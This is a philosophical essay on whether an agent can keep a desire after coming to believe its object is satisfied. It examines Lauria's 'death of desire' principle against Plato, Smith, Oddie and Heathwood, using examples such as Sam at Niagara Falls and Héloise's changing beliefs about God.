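# Whether an agent can keep a desire after coming to believe its object is satisfied

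## The question, and what it means to believe a desire satisfied

A desire is a state of mind directed at something a person wants to be the case, such as that she sees the ocean or that a friend recovers. Philosophers disagree about what desires are and how they end. One claim, which goes back at least to Plato's *Symposium*, is that nobody can keep wanting something to be the case after coming to believe that it is. Others think this is false, or true only of some desires. The answer matters to decision theory, which assigns numbers to desires, and to the design of artificial agents, which need some rule for what to do about a goal once they believe it has been achieved.

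Federico Lauria's *The ‘Guise of the Ought-to-Be’* (2017) gives a case that makes the old claim look right. Sam wants to see Niagara Falls, and Mary takes him there. As they look at the water, Sam says, "I want to see Niagara Falls." Mary, surprised, points out that he is seeing them. Lauria's doctoral thesis, *The Logic of the Liver*, gives a longer version, in which Sam answers that he knows he is seeing the Falls now and that he wants to see them now, and Mary tells him he is a poet.

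Sam claims to want the very thing he believes he already has, and it is hard to say what he still lacks or what he could do about it. He could understandably want to go on looking, or to come back tomorrow, but those are different desires, and he has claimed neither. Lauria concludes that Sam has misdescribed his own mind.

Suppose a parent knows that her daughter is healthy. If asked whether she wants her daughter to be healthy, she will say that of course she does. She would find it bizarre to be told that she had stopped wanting this at the last good check-up. Unlike Sam's sentence, hers sounds fine, even though her belief is as secure as his.

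A first look at the Falls ends, while health continues over time. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, applies this difference to a similar case, the desire to live a long and healthy life. He argues that when someone has been healthy so far, this desire is being satisfied but has not yet been fully satisfied. By the same reasoning, the parent wants her daughter to be healthy for years to come, so she cannot yet believe that her desire has been satisfied. That seems right for many parents on most days. It is less clear that it covers a parent who wants her daughter to be well this afternoon and knows this afternoon that she is. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether a parent can have such a desire or is only glad that her daughter is well.

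### What can happen to someone who wants something

The *object* of a desire is the state of affairs the agent wants, usually written as a proposition *p*. The desire is *satisfied* when *p* is true, and *believed satisfied* when the agent believes *p*. The agent doesn't have to do anything for the desire to be satisfied. As Lauria points out, rain satisfies a desire for rain, whatever caused the rain.

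Everyday talk of "getting what you want" runs together several events:

- *p* becomes true. Sam is now in front of Niagara Falls.
- The agent comes to believe *p*. Sam recognises where he is.
- The agent tires of *p*, which psychologists call satiation. After three hours Sam has had enough of water.
- The agent changes her mind about *p*'s worth. Sam reads that engineers divert much of the river to power stations, and decides that the Falls are a sham.

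The question concerns only what happens when an agent comes to believe that a desire is satisfied, whether or not it is. Lauria's example shows that satisfying a desire is not enough to end it. Sam wants to see Niagara and is looking at it, but he thinks it is Victoria Falls, so he still wants to see Niagara. If he were instead looking at Victoria Falls and believed it was Niagara, then on Lauria's view he would lose the desire without having satisfied it.

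Satiation or a change of mind can end a desire, whatever the agent believes about *p*. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, mention a person who becomes content with never having seen Paris. Her desire to see it fades, though she never thinks that she has seen it.

We can find out what ended a desire by removing the belief that it was satisfied. Suppose Mary shows Sam on a map that they drove to the wrong waterfall. If his desire ended only because he believed it was satisfied, it should return. If boredom or disillusion ended it, the news will not bring it back.

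This later stage, where the agent gives up the belief, is awkward for anyone who thinks the desire stopped existing. They have to explain what produced the desire that comes back, and whether it is the old one or a new one with the same object. Lauria holds that desires rest on evaluations, and that a person can go on evaluating *p* positively while believing that *p*. He could therefore say that the evaluation stays in place throughout and produces a desire again once the belief is gone. Someone who thinks the desire survives has a simpler explanation, which is that it was there all along. Both explanations fit Sam's behaviour at every stage, so watching what he does next may not settle the matter.

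According to what Lauria calls the *death of desire principle*, a desire for *p* ceases to exist once the subject represents *p* as obtaining. Lauria uses "represents" broadly, to cover not only believing that *p*, which is the usual case, but also perceiving that *p* or its merely seeming to one that *p*. In the thesis, Lauria adds two conditions. First, the belief must be that *p* is or has been the case, since a person can want to go to Los Angeles while believing that she will. Second, the belief must be strong enough to exclude serious doubt. For example, Sam, waiting at the airport, may slightly believe that Mary's plane has not crashed and still very much want it not to have crashed.

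### Belief, degrees of belief, and how they change

That last condition brings in two ways of describing belief. *Full belief* is accepting *p* outright, as settled. *Credence* is degree of belief, a probability between 0 and 1. The two do not always match. A man may fully believe that he locked his front door, and plan his day on that assumption, yet refuse to bet his house against a pound that he did, which suggests that his credence is slightly below 1.

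If the question is put in terms of full belief, it has a yes-or-no answer, because an agent who accepts *p* either still has the desire or doesn't. If it is put in terms of credence, the question is how the strength of the desire changes as credence rises. As the parent's credence in her daughter's health climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, her desire might shrink along with the remaining doubt, stay level, or drop at some point. Lauria writes of "a sufficient degree of credence", which implies a drop somewhere. He gives no figure, and it would be strange if the desire vanished between 0.97 and 0.98.

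For changes in full belief the standard account is the AGM framework, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows logically from its members. The definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* distinguish three operations on such a set:

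- *Expansion* adds *p* and removes nothing; the result is the smallest logically closed set that contains both the old beliefs and *p*. Sam has no idea whether the car park is open, Mary tells him that it is, and he adds this to what he believes.
- *Contraction* removes *p*, and the result is a part of the old set. Sam hears that Mary was guessing, and goes back to having no view.
- *Revision* adds *p* and at the same time removes other sentences, so that the new set is consistent. Sam thought that the car park was shut, sees cars driving in, and swaps one belief for the other.

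Coming to believe that a desire is satisfied can expand an agent's beliefs or revise them. A parent waiting for test results has no settled view about her daughter's health, so good results add a belief without replacing one. Sam, in the car, believes that he is not yet seeing the Falls, so on arrival he has to give up that belief.

The usual rule for updating credences is *conditionalisation*. When an agent learns *A*, she sets her new credence in any *B* to her old credence in *B* given *A*, which is her old credence in *A* and *B* together divided by her old credence in *A*. Suppose a mother has a credence of 0.9 that her daughter is healthy. She thinks a clean blood test is 95 per cent likely if the girl is healthy and 20 per cent likely if she is not. Her credence in a clean result is then (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875. When the test comes back clean, her credence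 that her daughter is healthy rises to 0.855 ÷ 0.875, or about 0.98.

If the agent learns *p* itself, her credence in *p* goes to 1. Conditionalising can never lower it again, because a proposition with credence 1 keeps that credence given any further evidence to which she gave some chance. When an agent comes to believe *p* and later gives up the belief, the change is easy to describe as an expansion followed by a contraction. Conditionalisation has no matching pair of steps for credences, unless her credence in *p* stayed below 1. A theory of desire built on conditionalisation can therefore describe Sam's certainty that he has reached Niagara, but not his later discovery that he hasn't.

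All of these rules govern beliefs. Nothing in them fixes what should happen to a desire when the belief arrives.

### Direction of fit

The usual contrast between belief and desire might seem to settle the question. Beliefs should match the world, and the world should match desires. If Sam believes it is sunny in London when it is raining, he ought to change his belief, but if he wants it to be sunny, the rain is no reason for him to stop wanting sun. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. Sobel and Copp retell Elizabeth Anscombe's example, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

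In 1994 Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a more exact account, which Sobel and Copp quote in full. He held that when someone perceives, or seems to perceive, that *p* is false, they will usually stop believing *p*, but a desire that *p* "tends to endure" and disposes them to bring *p* about.

Smith's account describes how belief and desire each respond to a perception that *not-p*, but leaves open what happens to a desire that *p* when the agent perceives that *p*. One could add that the desire then tends to disappear, which gives something close to the death of desire principle, or that it tends to persist without prompting any action for the moment. Both additions are consistent with what Smith wrote. Anscombe's shopping example doesn't settle the question either, because once the basket matches the list there is no mistake to locate. Shoppers may then throw the list away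 or keep it until they have paid.

Sobel and Copp doubt the account even for the cases it does cover. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, until they start to lose, and then she stops. Her desire that they do well ends just when Smith expects it to endure. They also object to the word "perception" on either of two readings. If it means a mere appearance, it need not drive out a belief. An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road and has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. If it amounts to a belief, Smith has used belief to explain what belief is. That circularity does not matter here, since the present question takes belief for granted and asks how one belief affects one desire. Sue's case is a greater problem because it suggests that desires can depend on beliefs in ways their direction of fit does not reveal, so it is unsafe to infer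 an answer from that metaphor.

### Whether it can persist, and whether it should

So far the question has been whether a desire for *p* can psychologically exist alongside the belief that *p*. A separate, normative question is whether keeping the desire is coherent. Lauria means his principle psychologically, so it implies that Sam cannot be in the state he reports. A critic might imagine a capricious person who gets what she wants, knows that she has it, and still wants it on a whim. If such people exist, the principle is false as psychology, though one might still say that they ought to stop desiring what they know they have.

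Lauria rejects this appeal to a norm. He argues that a requirement of reason makes sense only if people can breach it, and he thinks nobody can breach this one. He also finds nothing that would make the combination irrational, because evidence that *p* is the case is not evidence against *p*'s being good. Opponents who think the combination does occur can use this second point to argue that there is nothing wrong with it.

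The psychological answer depends heavily on what a desire is, as three of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrate. If desiring *p* is being disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring *p* about, then a person who believes *p* seems to have nothing left to do, and the disposition is either gone or idle. If it is being disposed to take pleasure when it seems that *p*, and displeasure when it seems that not-*p*, then believing *p* is the condition in which the pleasure should come. If it is believing that *p* is good, then learning that *p* need not change it. Two philosophers could agree about everything the parent feels, and about what she would do if her daughter fell ill, and still disagree about whether she *wants* her daughter to be healthy. The dispute is therefore partly about how to use a word, but not entirely, because a theory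 that uses desires to explain action must specify which states explain it.

Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether people can want what they believe they already have. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Happiness Having What You Want, Wanting What You Have, or Both?* reports work by the psychologists Jeff Larsen and Amie McKibban, who asked undergraduates which of 52 things they owned. Students who had a car then rated how much they wanted the car they had. Their ratings are a problem for anyone who thinks it makes no sense to ask this, but less of a problem if "I want my car" is taken to mean "I want to keep my car" or "I like it".

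Lauria and Deonna (2017), in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on desire, count the death of desire principle among the field's dogmas, often assumed but rarely examined. Its defenders hold that a desire ends when the agent comes to believe it is satisfied, and that whatever remains is another attitude or a desire with another object. Their opponents hold that the desire survives as a valuation, a preference or a readiness to protect what one has. The third answer is that it depends on how one measures desire. An agent who already believes that *p* can get no pleasure from the news that *p*, yet still consider *p* better than not-*p* by exactly as much as before.

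## The view that desire ends with the belief that it is satisfied

Plato gave the classic argument for this view in the *Symposium* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1925). Socrates asks Agathon whether a person who desires something has it at the time, and Agathon says probably not. Socrates replies that whoever desires something must lack it, so a tall man cannot wish to be tall, nor a strong man to be strong.

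Socrates then raises an objection to his own claim: healthy people say that they want to be healthy, and rich people that they want to be rich. He answers that they have these things now "whether they wish it or not", and asks how anyone could desire what they already have. He suggests they must mean that they wish to have in the future what they have now. Agathon agrees, but soon realizes that if Love desires beauty, then Love lacks it, which contradicts his earlier speech calling Love beautiful.

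The remark about having things whether one wishes it or not adds little to Socrates' argument. A short man is also short at this moment whether he wishes it or not, and he can't change his present height by wishing. Yet Socrates needs him to be able to wish that he were tall, since he lacks height. So a person's inability to change how things are now does not rule out desires about the present. The argument depends entirely on the premise that desire requires lack, which Agathon grants without asking for a reason.

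### Wanting to keep what one has

The reply about the future has lasted better. It is the earliest use of a *successor desire*, a new desire that replaces the old one and has a different object. According to Plato's Socrates, a man who is healthy at noon on Tuesday and knows it cannot want to be healthy at that moment, but he can want to be healthy afterwards, because he does not yet have that later health. When he says "I want to be healthy", he leaves out the time, and the listener has to supply one that makes sense. In a passage of *The Passions of the Soul* that Lauria quotes in his thesis, Descartes likewise held that desire always regards the future, and that where a person already has some good, it extends only to keeping it.

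Wanting to have something and wanting to go on having it are two desires, since a person can have either without the other. A bridegroom may care a great deal about being well on his wedding day without thinking about the day after. The worry is that if a defender of the view may add "and to go on having it" to whatever people say they want, no report of wanting what one has could ever count against the view.

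Lauria tries to justify the addition by discussing a case from the philosopher Chris Heathwood. A miser whom Heathwood calls Cheapskate has left his dirty car outside when it starts to rain. A friend bets that he would prefer to have the car in the garage. Cheapskate says he wants it right where it is, because the rain will wash it for free. Heathwood takes this to mean that Cheapskate wants the car to be where he knows it is. Lauria thinks that he wants it to *stay* there. If the car vanished an instant after he spoke, Cheapskate would be very disappointed, which suggests that he wanted more than to have it there for an instant. Lauria admits that Heathwood can account for the disappointment too, because if Cheapskate's desire lasts from one moment to the next, the car's disappearance will frustrate it. Lauria concludes only that his description is at least as plausible as Heathwood's.

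The car-washing example helps Lauria because washing a car takes time. A fairer test would use an object that nobody could want to prolong. Suppose a gambler has bet on heads and the coin comes up heads. If he now says that he wants the coin to have come up heads, a successor desire cannot explain his remark, since nothing about the toss remains to be continued. Defenders of the view have to say that he is expressing another attitude. Paul Boghossian, whom Lauria also quotes, takes this position, saying that once someone believes that *p* has occurred, he can be glad that it has but cannot want it to occur.

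Cravings raise a different problem, because getting what one wants can make the wanting stronger. Mary wants some salted peanuts, eats some, and wants them more than before. Lauria denies that this is a single desire that continues after it is satisfied. Perhaps Mary now wants *more* peanuts, which is a new object, or perhaps each mouthful causes a new desire of the same kind. She may even want to reach the point where the craving stops. If it were one desire throughout, he argues, its object would have to be a long conjunction, peanuts now and peanuts a minute later and so on, and Mary would know that she had satisfied only part of it. This seems right about peanuts, since a craving that returns after every handful looks much more like a series of desires than one long desire.

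### Is gladness a different attitude?

In the gambler's case, the view depends on treating gladness as distinct from desire. Several of the older writers Lauria collects are relevant to whether the two are distinct, but not all of them support his position.

Thomas Aquinas wrote that the object of sensual desire is something pleasant considered as absent, just as the object of memory is something considered as past. Anthony Kenny later concluded that one can no more want what one already has than remember what is happening now. The comparison explains how one event could be the object of two attitudes in turn. A person sees an accident and afterwards remembers it, and nobody thinks that the remembering is the same state as the seeing. But there are independent grounds for separating sight from memory, since they work differently and go wrong in different ways. Aquinas's comparison gives no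 such grounds for separating desire from gladness.

John Locke defined desire as the uneasiness a person feels at the absence of something whose enjoyment she associates with delight. Gladness is not an uneasy state, so on this definition desire and gladness feel different, and getting the desired thing would normally relieve the uneasiness. But many desires involve no uneasiness. Someone can want a distant cousin's exams to go well and hardly think about them from one week to the next.

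Thomas Hobbes gives this view only weak support. He thought that desire and love are "the same thing", and that people say "desire" when the object is absent and, mostly, "love" when it is present. If so, when a person gets what she wanted, the only change is that her state is no longer called "desire". Someone who thinks that desire survives the belief that it is satisfied could therefore accept Hobbes's account and object only to his vocabulary.

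### What the principle claims

Lauria's principle concerns what people believe they have, whereas Plato wrote about what they actually have. Graham Oddie rejects the principle, but in a passage that Lauria quotes, he suggests that it is the most Plato could have shown. The principle also covers wishes about the past, which end when a person comes to believe that the past was as she wished. A woman who believes that she has been to Los Angeles cannot wish that she had been there, though she can wish that she hadn't. Since some wishes are about the past, Lauria does not accept the old formula that all desire is about the future.

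Lauria has good reason to let perceptions and appearances end a desire, as well as beliefs. Sam, standing at the railing, does not need to form a separate judgement that he is seeing Niagara Falls before his desire to see them can lapse. As worded, though, the principle is too broad. Suppose a thirsty traveller in the desert sees what looks like water ahead. She knows that it is a mirage, and she wants there to be water ahead. Since it seems to her that there is water, the principle implies that she has no such desire, but she plainly does. Lauria could fix this by counting only the appearances that a subject accepts, and the principle would still cover the cases he cares about.

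Lauria's chief evidence is how strange it is for Sam to announce, at the Falls, that he wants to see the Falls. In the thesis, Lauria rules out two explanations and concludes that the strangeness comes from what desires are. "I want *p* and I believe *p*" is not a contradiction like "it is raining and it is not raining". It also differs from the sentences in G. E. Moore's puzzle, such as "it is raining and I don't believe that it is", in which a speaker expresses an attitude and also denies having it.

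Intentions also support the view, since it is equally odd to think that Sam intends to climb a mountain he believes he has just climbed. Lauria argues that similar principles hold for all states that call for the world to change, such as wishing and trying, and that anyone who denies the principle for desire must therefore explain why desire is an exception.

Lauria's challenge is easier to meet than he suggests. People form intentions in order to settle what they will do, so once they believe they have done it, nothing is left to settle. Desires don't have to settle what anyone will do. Lauria himself insists that the two differ, since he holds that an intention is satisfied only if the person acts, while a desire for rain is satisfied if it rains. One can therefore accept that an intention ends with the belief that it is satisfied and still doubt that a desire does.

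Lauria also finds a parallel outside this group, in suspicion, but it counts against his view. A detective who suspects that the butler did it stops suspecting when she becomes convinced, but only because her confidence in his guilt has grown until "suspicion" is too weak a word for it. If desire were like suspicion, believing it satisfied would change only what we call it, as Hobbes thought.

### Nothing left to do

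If the principle is true, something about desire should explain it. A popular explanation begins from the theory that desires are dispositions to act. Lauria finds versions of it in David Armstrong and Dennis Stampe, and more recently in Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker. Stampe's example is wanting a hat. If the desire is to give someone a basis for doing anything, then having a hat must be something that is not yet so, or at least might not be. The thesis sets out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

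1. A person is disposed to bring *p* about only if she believes that there is something she can do, or could do, to bring it about.
2. If she believes that *p* already obtains, she does not believe that there is anything she could do to bring it about.
3. So if she believes that *p* obtains, she is not disposed to bring it about.
4. To desire *p* is to be disposed to bring it about.
5. So if she believes that *p* obtains, she does not desire it.

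Desdemona, for example, cannot be disposed to marry Othello if she knows that she has already married him. The argument is attractive because it relies only on the ordinary fact that people don't set about doing what they think is done.

Lauria attacks the second step. Suppose Othello believes that he has just drunk a particular gin and tonic, and also that he can travel back in time and change the past. He may then think he could do something to bring it about that he has that very drink, so he may still be disposed to have it. But Lauria says his desire for it ended the instant he believed he had drunk it. If the disposition is still there and the desire is not, they cannot be the same thing.

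The example is weaker than it looks, because the condition it relies on includes the desire in question. Lauria calls Othello disposed to have the drink because he would act to get it if he went back *and wanted it again*. But a man with no wish to eat chalk would presumably eat some if he came to want it, and nobody would say that he is disposed to eat chalk now. Without the renewed desire, it is hard to see why Othello would do anything, since he thinks he has had his drink. If he could change the past, he could make it the case that he never had the drink, and perhaps undo that change afterwards, but he has no reason to do either.

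The words "or could do" in the first step raise a difficulty. They are meant to cover people like Romeo, who wants to change the past but knows that he can't. On this theory, he is still disposed to act, and so has a desire, because he would try if he believed that he could. He needs that belief to act on the disposition, but not to have it. If so, it is hard to deny that the same is true of the parent who knows that her daughter is healthy. She does nothing today because she thinks nothing needs doing, but she would act at once if she came to think otherwise. By this reasoning, she still has the disposition, just as a glass on a shelf is still fragile when nobody is hitting it, so she still has the desire and the principle is false.

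A defender can avoid this by saying that nobody even has the disposition unless she believes that she can do something. The argument then works, but Romeo no longer counts as having a desire. Lauria says that Döring and Eker accept something like this and class such cases as wishes. But the explanation then covers only part of what it was meant to explain. The woman who believes that she has been to Los Angeles cannot wish that she had been, and her earlier wish never involved a disposition that the belief could remove. Whatever ended her wish may also end desires.

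The second step also faces a problem in cases without time travel. In a gale, a man leans against a barn door to keep it shut. He believes that the door is shut and that it is shut because he is leaning on it. Socrates' reply would again be that the man is only making the door *stay* shut. But his leaning keeps the door shut at each moment, including this one. So a person who believes that *p* obtains can still have something to do about *p*, even at the time.

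Lauria also objects that the theory makes a desire's satisfaction depend on the agent's own action. Sam wants Mary to come to the party. If his desire is a disposition to get her there, Lauria argues, then it is satisfied only when he gets her there. When Mary comes of her own accord, Sam sees her and knows he had nothing to do with it. He therefore does not believe that his disposition has achieved anything, and the theory seems to allow him to go on wanting her to come. This need not worry the theory's defenders much. A thermostat turns the heating off when the room is warm enough, even if the sun warmed it. Sam's efforts to bring Mary can likewise stop because he sees her there, however she came.

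### Why finding something good is not enough

Some philosophers think instead that to desire something is to evaluate it positively, either by believing that it is good or by having it appear good. Lauria argues that no theory of this sort can explain the principle. Evaluating something positively is compatible with believing that it is the case, and some evaluations require that belief. A person cannot be happy that Mary is on their side without believing that she is. If desires were evaluations, one would expect them also to be compatible with the belief that they are satisfied.

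Evaluative theorists may answer that desire is a special kind of evaluation, one that ends when the agent comes to believe the desire is satisfied. Lauria replies that they must then explain what makes it special. Without an explanation, they have merely added to their theory the principle that desire ends with this belief. They cannot derive the principle from the idea that desire presents things as good, because things do not stop being good when they happen.

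In the thesis Lauria considers a subtler version, on which to desire *p* is to represent it as something that *would be* good. He finds that a person can represent *p* this way while believing that *p* is the case, even though people usually say "would be" about what is not the case. Someone may believe that if it rained, that would be good, then notice that it is raining, and conclude that something good is happening. She can still believe the conditional after drawing that conclusion from it. Lauria thinks it makes no difference if "would be" belongs to the manner of representing rather than the content, because people can also imagine that it is raining while believing that it is.

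This is his most successful argument against a rival. It shows that an evaluation gives no reason for a desire to end once the agent believes it is satisfied. It cannot show that the evaluative theories are false, because a theorist who is confident that desires are evaluations can conclude, as Oddie does, that the principle is mistaken. Lauria says that she would still have to explain why so many desires *seem* to obey the principle, which is a fair but weaker objection.

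### What ought to be

Lauria's own theory replaces the good with the *ought*. To desire *p*, he holds, is to represent *p* as what ought to be. He has in mind the "ought" in "cancer ought not to exist", which is about how things should be and gives nobody in particular an obligation. Nor is a desire a belief that *p* ought to be. The "ought" belongs to the way in which the person represents *p*, as pastness belongs to the way in which someone who remembers a party represents the party. He calls this the *deontic* view, "deontic" being the philosopher's word for whatever concerns norms. Its explanation of the principle, which Lauria gives most fully in the thesis, comes down to this:

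1. To desire *p* is to represent it as what ought to be, and to believe *p* is to represent it as actual.
2. No state of affairs can be actual and also be one that ought to be, at the same time.
3. Where two such features exclude each other, nobody can represent the same thing in both ways at once.
4. So nobody can desire *p* and believe *p* at once.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Lauria supports it by noting that it sounds odd to say both that Sam ought to answer a question now and that he has now answered it. It seems that once Sam has answered, he no longer ought to. A norm is in force until someone meets it and then disappears, as Lauria thinks a desire does.

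But people often judge that what is the case also ought to be. A driver waiting at a red light ought to be standing still, and she is. In the standard logic of obligation, "*p*" and "it ought to be that *p*" are consistent, and the ideal world is one in which everything is as it ought to be. On Lauria's second step, that world would contain no oughts. One of the examples Lauria uses to introduce his "ought", the thought that Mary's being happy is how things should be, raises the same problem, because people usually say that sort of thing when Mary is happy.

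Lauria raises a further difficulty himself. Suppose that someone ought not to be smoking now. If what ought to be is never actual, then she is smoking now, and every ban on smoking is broken for as long as it is in force. He answers that the ban applies to the moments just ahead. Socrates said the same about the desire for health, but the answer is less convincing for norms than for desires. A passenger on a plane who isn't smoking is complying with the rule now, as well as being bound by it for the next moment.

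The remark about Sam and the question probably sounds so odd because answering a question is a single act, and performing it discharges the obligation. Being happy or standing still at a red light is a condition, and being in a condition doesn't remove the reason for being in it. Lauria says he sees no reason to think that oughts about how things should be behave differently from oughts about what to do, but this difference between acts and conditions seems to be one.

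The third step is also open to doubt. A person can believe two things that cannot both be true, and Lauria allows that self-deceived people sometimes believe *p* and also believe not-*p*. He thinks the conflict between desire and belief goes deeper because it lies in how the person represents *p*, not in what she represents. He compares it to believing that a single event is wholly in the past and also wholly in the future, which he finds psychologically impossible. Perhaps it is, but he gives little reason to think that self-deception must stop there.

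Towards the end of the chapter, Lauria retreats from much of this. He accepts that the principle has apparent exceptions, such as his own desire to treat other people with respect, which seems compatible with his believing that he does. Norms have matching exceptions, since some people do respect others and are still supposed to. "Sometimes things are exactly as they should be," he writes. He now says that his theory requires only that desires and norms behave alike. If norms always lapse when people meet them, desires always end with the belief that they are satisfied, and if some norms stay in force, the corresponding desires may survive. He remains inclined to think that the exceptions disappear once one specifies the object of the desire carefully enough, but his account of desire does not depend on it.

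This retreat makes the deontic view easier to defend, but the view then gives the principle little support. Lauria and Deonna illustrate the principle with wanting to climb Mount Etna. Climbing Etna is an act that one completes, so a duty to do it once would lapse at the top, and on the deontic view the desire should lapse there too. The parent who wants her daughter to be well this afternoon, however, wants a condition to hold. If it ought to be that the girl is well this afternoon, that remains true at three o'clock, when she is well and her mother can see it. Lauria's own theory of desire therefore gives him no reason to say that the mother has stopped wanting it.

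## The view that desire survives that belief

If the mother still wants her daughter to be well this afternoon, her desire must be a state that can last while she believes the girl is well. Graham Oddie describes such a state in his chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna 2017), which also contains Lauria's essay. His example is a woman who changes her mind about God twice.

Héloise begins with no view on whether God exists, but she would much prefer that God did, and she hopes so. Then she comes across Anselm's ontological argument, which is meant to prove God's existence without appeal to experience. It convinces her, and she is deeply satisfied. Later she reads a summary of Epicurus's argument that the evil in the world counts against God's existence. She decides that Anselm's proof was a sham and that God does not exist, and she feels frustrated.

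Oddie holds that throughout these changes Héloise prefers that God exist. This preference makes her hopeful when she is uncertain, satisfied when she believes, and frustrated when she disbelieves. An atheist who was glad to live without God would have had the opposite feelings on reading the same two books.

According to Lauria's principle, a desire ends once a person takes its object to be the case. A defender of this principle has to say that Héloise wants God to exist, stops wanting it when Anselm convinces her that God does, and wants it again, or wishes for it, after reading Epicurus. The desire that returns has the same object as the old one and, as far as anyone can tell, the same strength. The obvious explanation is that she valued God's existence all along. But then her valuing it, together with her beliefs at each stage, already explains her hope, satisfaction and frustration, and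 the desire that comes and goes is not needed to explain any of them.

The desire that lasts can't be gladness, because gladness depends on the belief. Oddie imagines Moe and Joe competing for Olympic gold. Moe hears over a crackly loudspeaker that he has won and is delighted, but Joe is the actual winner. Once Moe learns this, he may wish he had won, but he can no longer take delight in having won.

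Oddie also has a more formal argument, adapted from Krister Bykvist, that the attitude people ought to match to goodness cannot require belief. Many philosophers hold that a state of affairs is good to some degree exactly when it is fitting to favour it to that degree. Let *E* be the state in which happy egrets exist, and let *F* be the state in which nobody capable of favouring anything ever exists. The argument then runs as follows:

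1. *E* and *F* together have some value, whether good, bad or neutral, so some degree of favouring or disfavouring fits them.
2. Suppose that favouring a state requires believing that it obtains.
3. Then anyone who favoured *E* and *F* together would have to believe that nobody favours anything.
4. That belief is incompatible with her favouring them, so nobody could coherently have the attitude that fits.
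5. So favouring a state cannot require believing that it obtains.

The proof is a problem for anyone who hopes that gladness can fully replace desire once the agent believes the desire's object is satisfied. Gladness requires belief, so it cannot be the general attitude that matches goodness. But the proof doesn't show that this general attitude is desire. A defender of Lauria's principle could accept every step and say that favouring is a different attitude from desire.

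### What Oddie concedes

Oddie thinks that both sides are partly right. He distinguishes a "thin" desire for a state, which is a preference for it over its absence, from "thick" desires, which combine that preference with some degree of belief. A *prospective* desire is a thin desire held by someone who is to some degree uncertain whether the state obtains or will obtain. Prospective desires, together with beliefs about what one can do, lead to action. When the uncertainty ends, so does the prospective desire, but the thin desire normally remains, just as a wall can change from scarlet to crimson and still be red.

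He applies this to an imagined case in which Hillary Clinton learns on election night in 2016 that she has won. She stops campaigning at once, and she won't say that she still wants to *become* the first female president, since that can happen only once. But it would not be odd for her to say that she is now what she most wants to *be*. She still has her preference for being president, though she no longer has the prospective desire.

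So Lauria's principle is true of prospective desires. That is a large concession, but it may not give the principle's defenders what they need. By Oddie's definition, a person who is certain that a state does *not* obtain has no prospective desire for it either. Yet Socrates thought a short man could wish to be tall, and Lauria thinks that people can want the past to have been different. Defenders of the principle therefore need a kind of desire that a person can have while certain that *p* is false but not while certain that *p* is true. They can define it as a preference for *p* in someone who doesn't believe *p*. But by that definition, when the desire ends, only the belief has changed, and the person still has the same preference, which no longer counts as a desire.

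This reply works only if the preference counts as a desire. It does on Oddie's theory, which holds that to desire something is for it to appear good, much as a rose can appear pink to someone who knows that she is looking through tinted glasses. Timothy Chappell, reviewing Oddie's earlier book *Value, Reality and Desire*, objects that things can appear good to people who do not desire them. His example is Iago, who sees that Othello is good and hates him for it. The example is not decisive, because Oddie can answer that what Iago sees as good about Othello and what he wants to be the case are different objects. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker give a simpler and directly relevant example. As Lauria and Deonna report it, someone can think it good that Obama was elected without desiring it, because she knows that it has happened. Oddie would say that she does desire it, in the thin sense. Neither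 side can use this case against the other without assuming its own view of desire.

### Pain one does not have

People try to avoid pain even while they are free of it. Anyone averse to toothache seems to want not to have it, and most of the time she knows she doesn't have it.

The argument needs a link between aversion and desire. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, assumes that being averse to something just is desiring that it not be so. Olivier Massin, whose essay Lauria and Deonna summarise, argues that the two attitudes define each other, as obligation and prohibition do. Stealing is forbidden exactly when not stealing is obligatory, and similarly, someone wants to wear a hat exactly when she is averse to not wearing one. If so, whenever Lauria's principle rules out a desire, it must also rule out an aversion. A woman without toothache could not be averse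 to toothache, even though that aversion is presumably why she brushes her teeth.

The defender has a good answer here. The woman brushes her teeth to prevent toothache next month, and she does not yet believe she will be free of it then. Nobody brushes their teeth to avoid a pain they would otherwise have at that instant. The defender can also draw on Massin's essay, since he thinks liking and disliking are not related in the way desire and aversion are. A man can like cheesecake and be indifferent to not eating any. So the woman may dislike toothache all the time, whether or not she has it, and be averse only to the toothaches she might still get.

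The aversion argument therefore has some force only where the unwanted thing is in the past. A man who narrowly missed a train that later crashed may shudder for years at the thought of having been on it, though he has no future crash on that train to avoid. If his shudder expresses an aversion to having been on board, then by Massin's equivalence he wants not to have been on board, even though he knows he wasn't. The defender will call his state relief or horror rather than a desire, just as he called the gambler's state gladness.

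### Pleasure while it lasts

Heathwood's theory of pleasure is much harder to reconcile with the principle, because it relies on a desire for something that is already happening. A massage, the warmth of the sun and the smell of fresh bread are all pleasant, but they have no obvious feeling in common. He proposes that each is pleasant because the person having the sensation wants to be having it.

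He reaches his exact definition by ruling out cases. The desire must be for the sensation for its own sake, because someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, even though the sting isn't pleasant. The person must want the sensation while he has it, not just beforehand, because a man who loved a sugary cereal as a child may long to taste it again and then find it much too sweet. The desire must also be directed at the particular sensation, with which the person is directly acquainted, because someone could wish that he were smelling roses while he is smelling them without noticing. On the resulting definition, a sensation that occurs at a time is a pleasure at that time if and only if its subject then desires, of that very sensation and for its own sake, that it be occurring then.

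Someone directly acquainted with a sensation ordinarily believes that she is having it. According to Lauria's principle, she then can't want to be having it, and if Heathwood's theory is right, she gets no pleasure from it. Heathwood notes that his theory, combined with the older claim of Aquinas and Kenny that nobody can want what he already has, implies that there are no sensory pleasures. He rejects the older claim for this reason, and he thinks that the claim that nobody can want what he believes he has fails for the same reason. His counterexample is Cheapskate, who wants his car to be out in the rain, where he knows it is.

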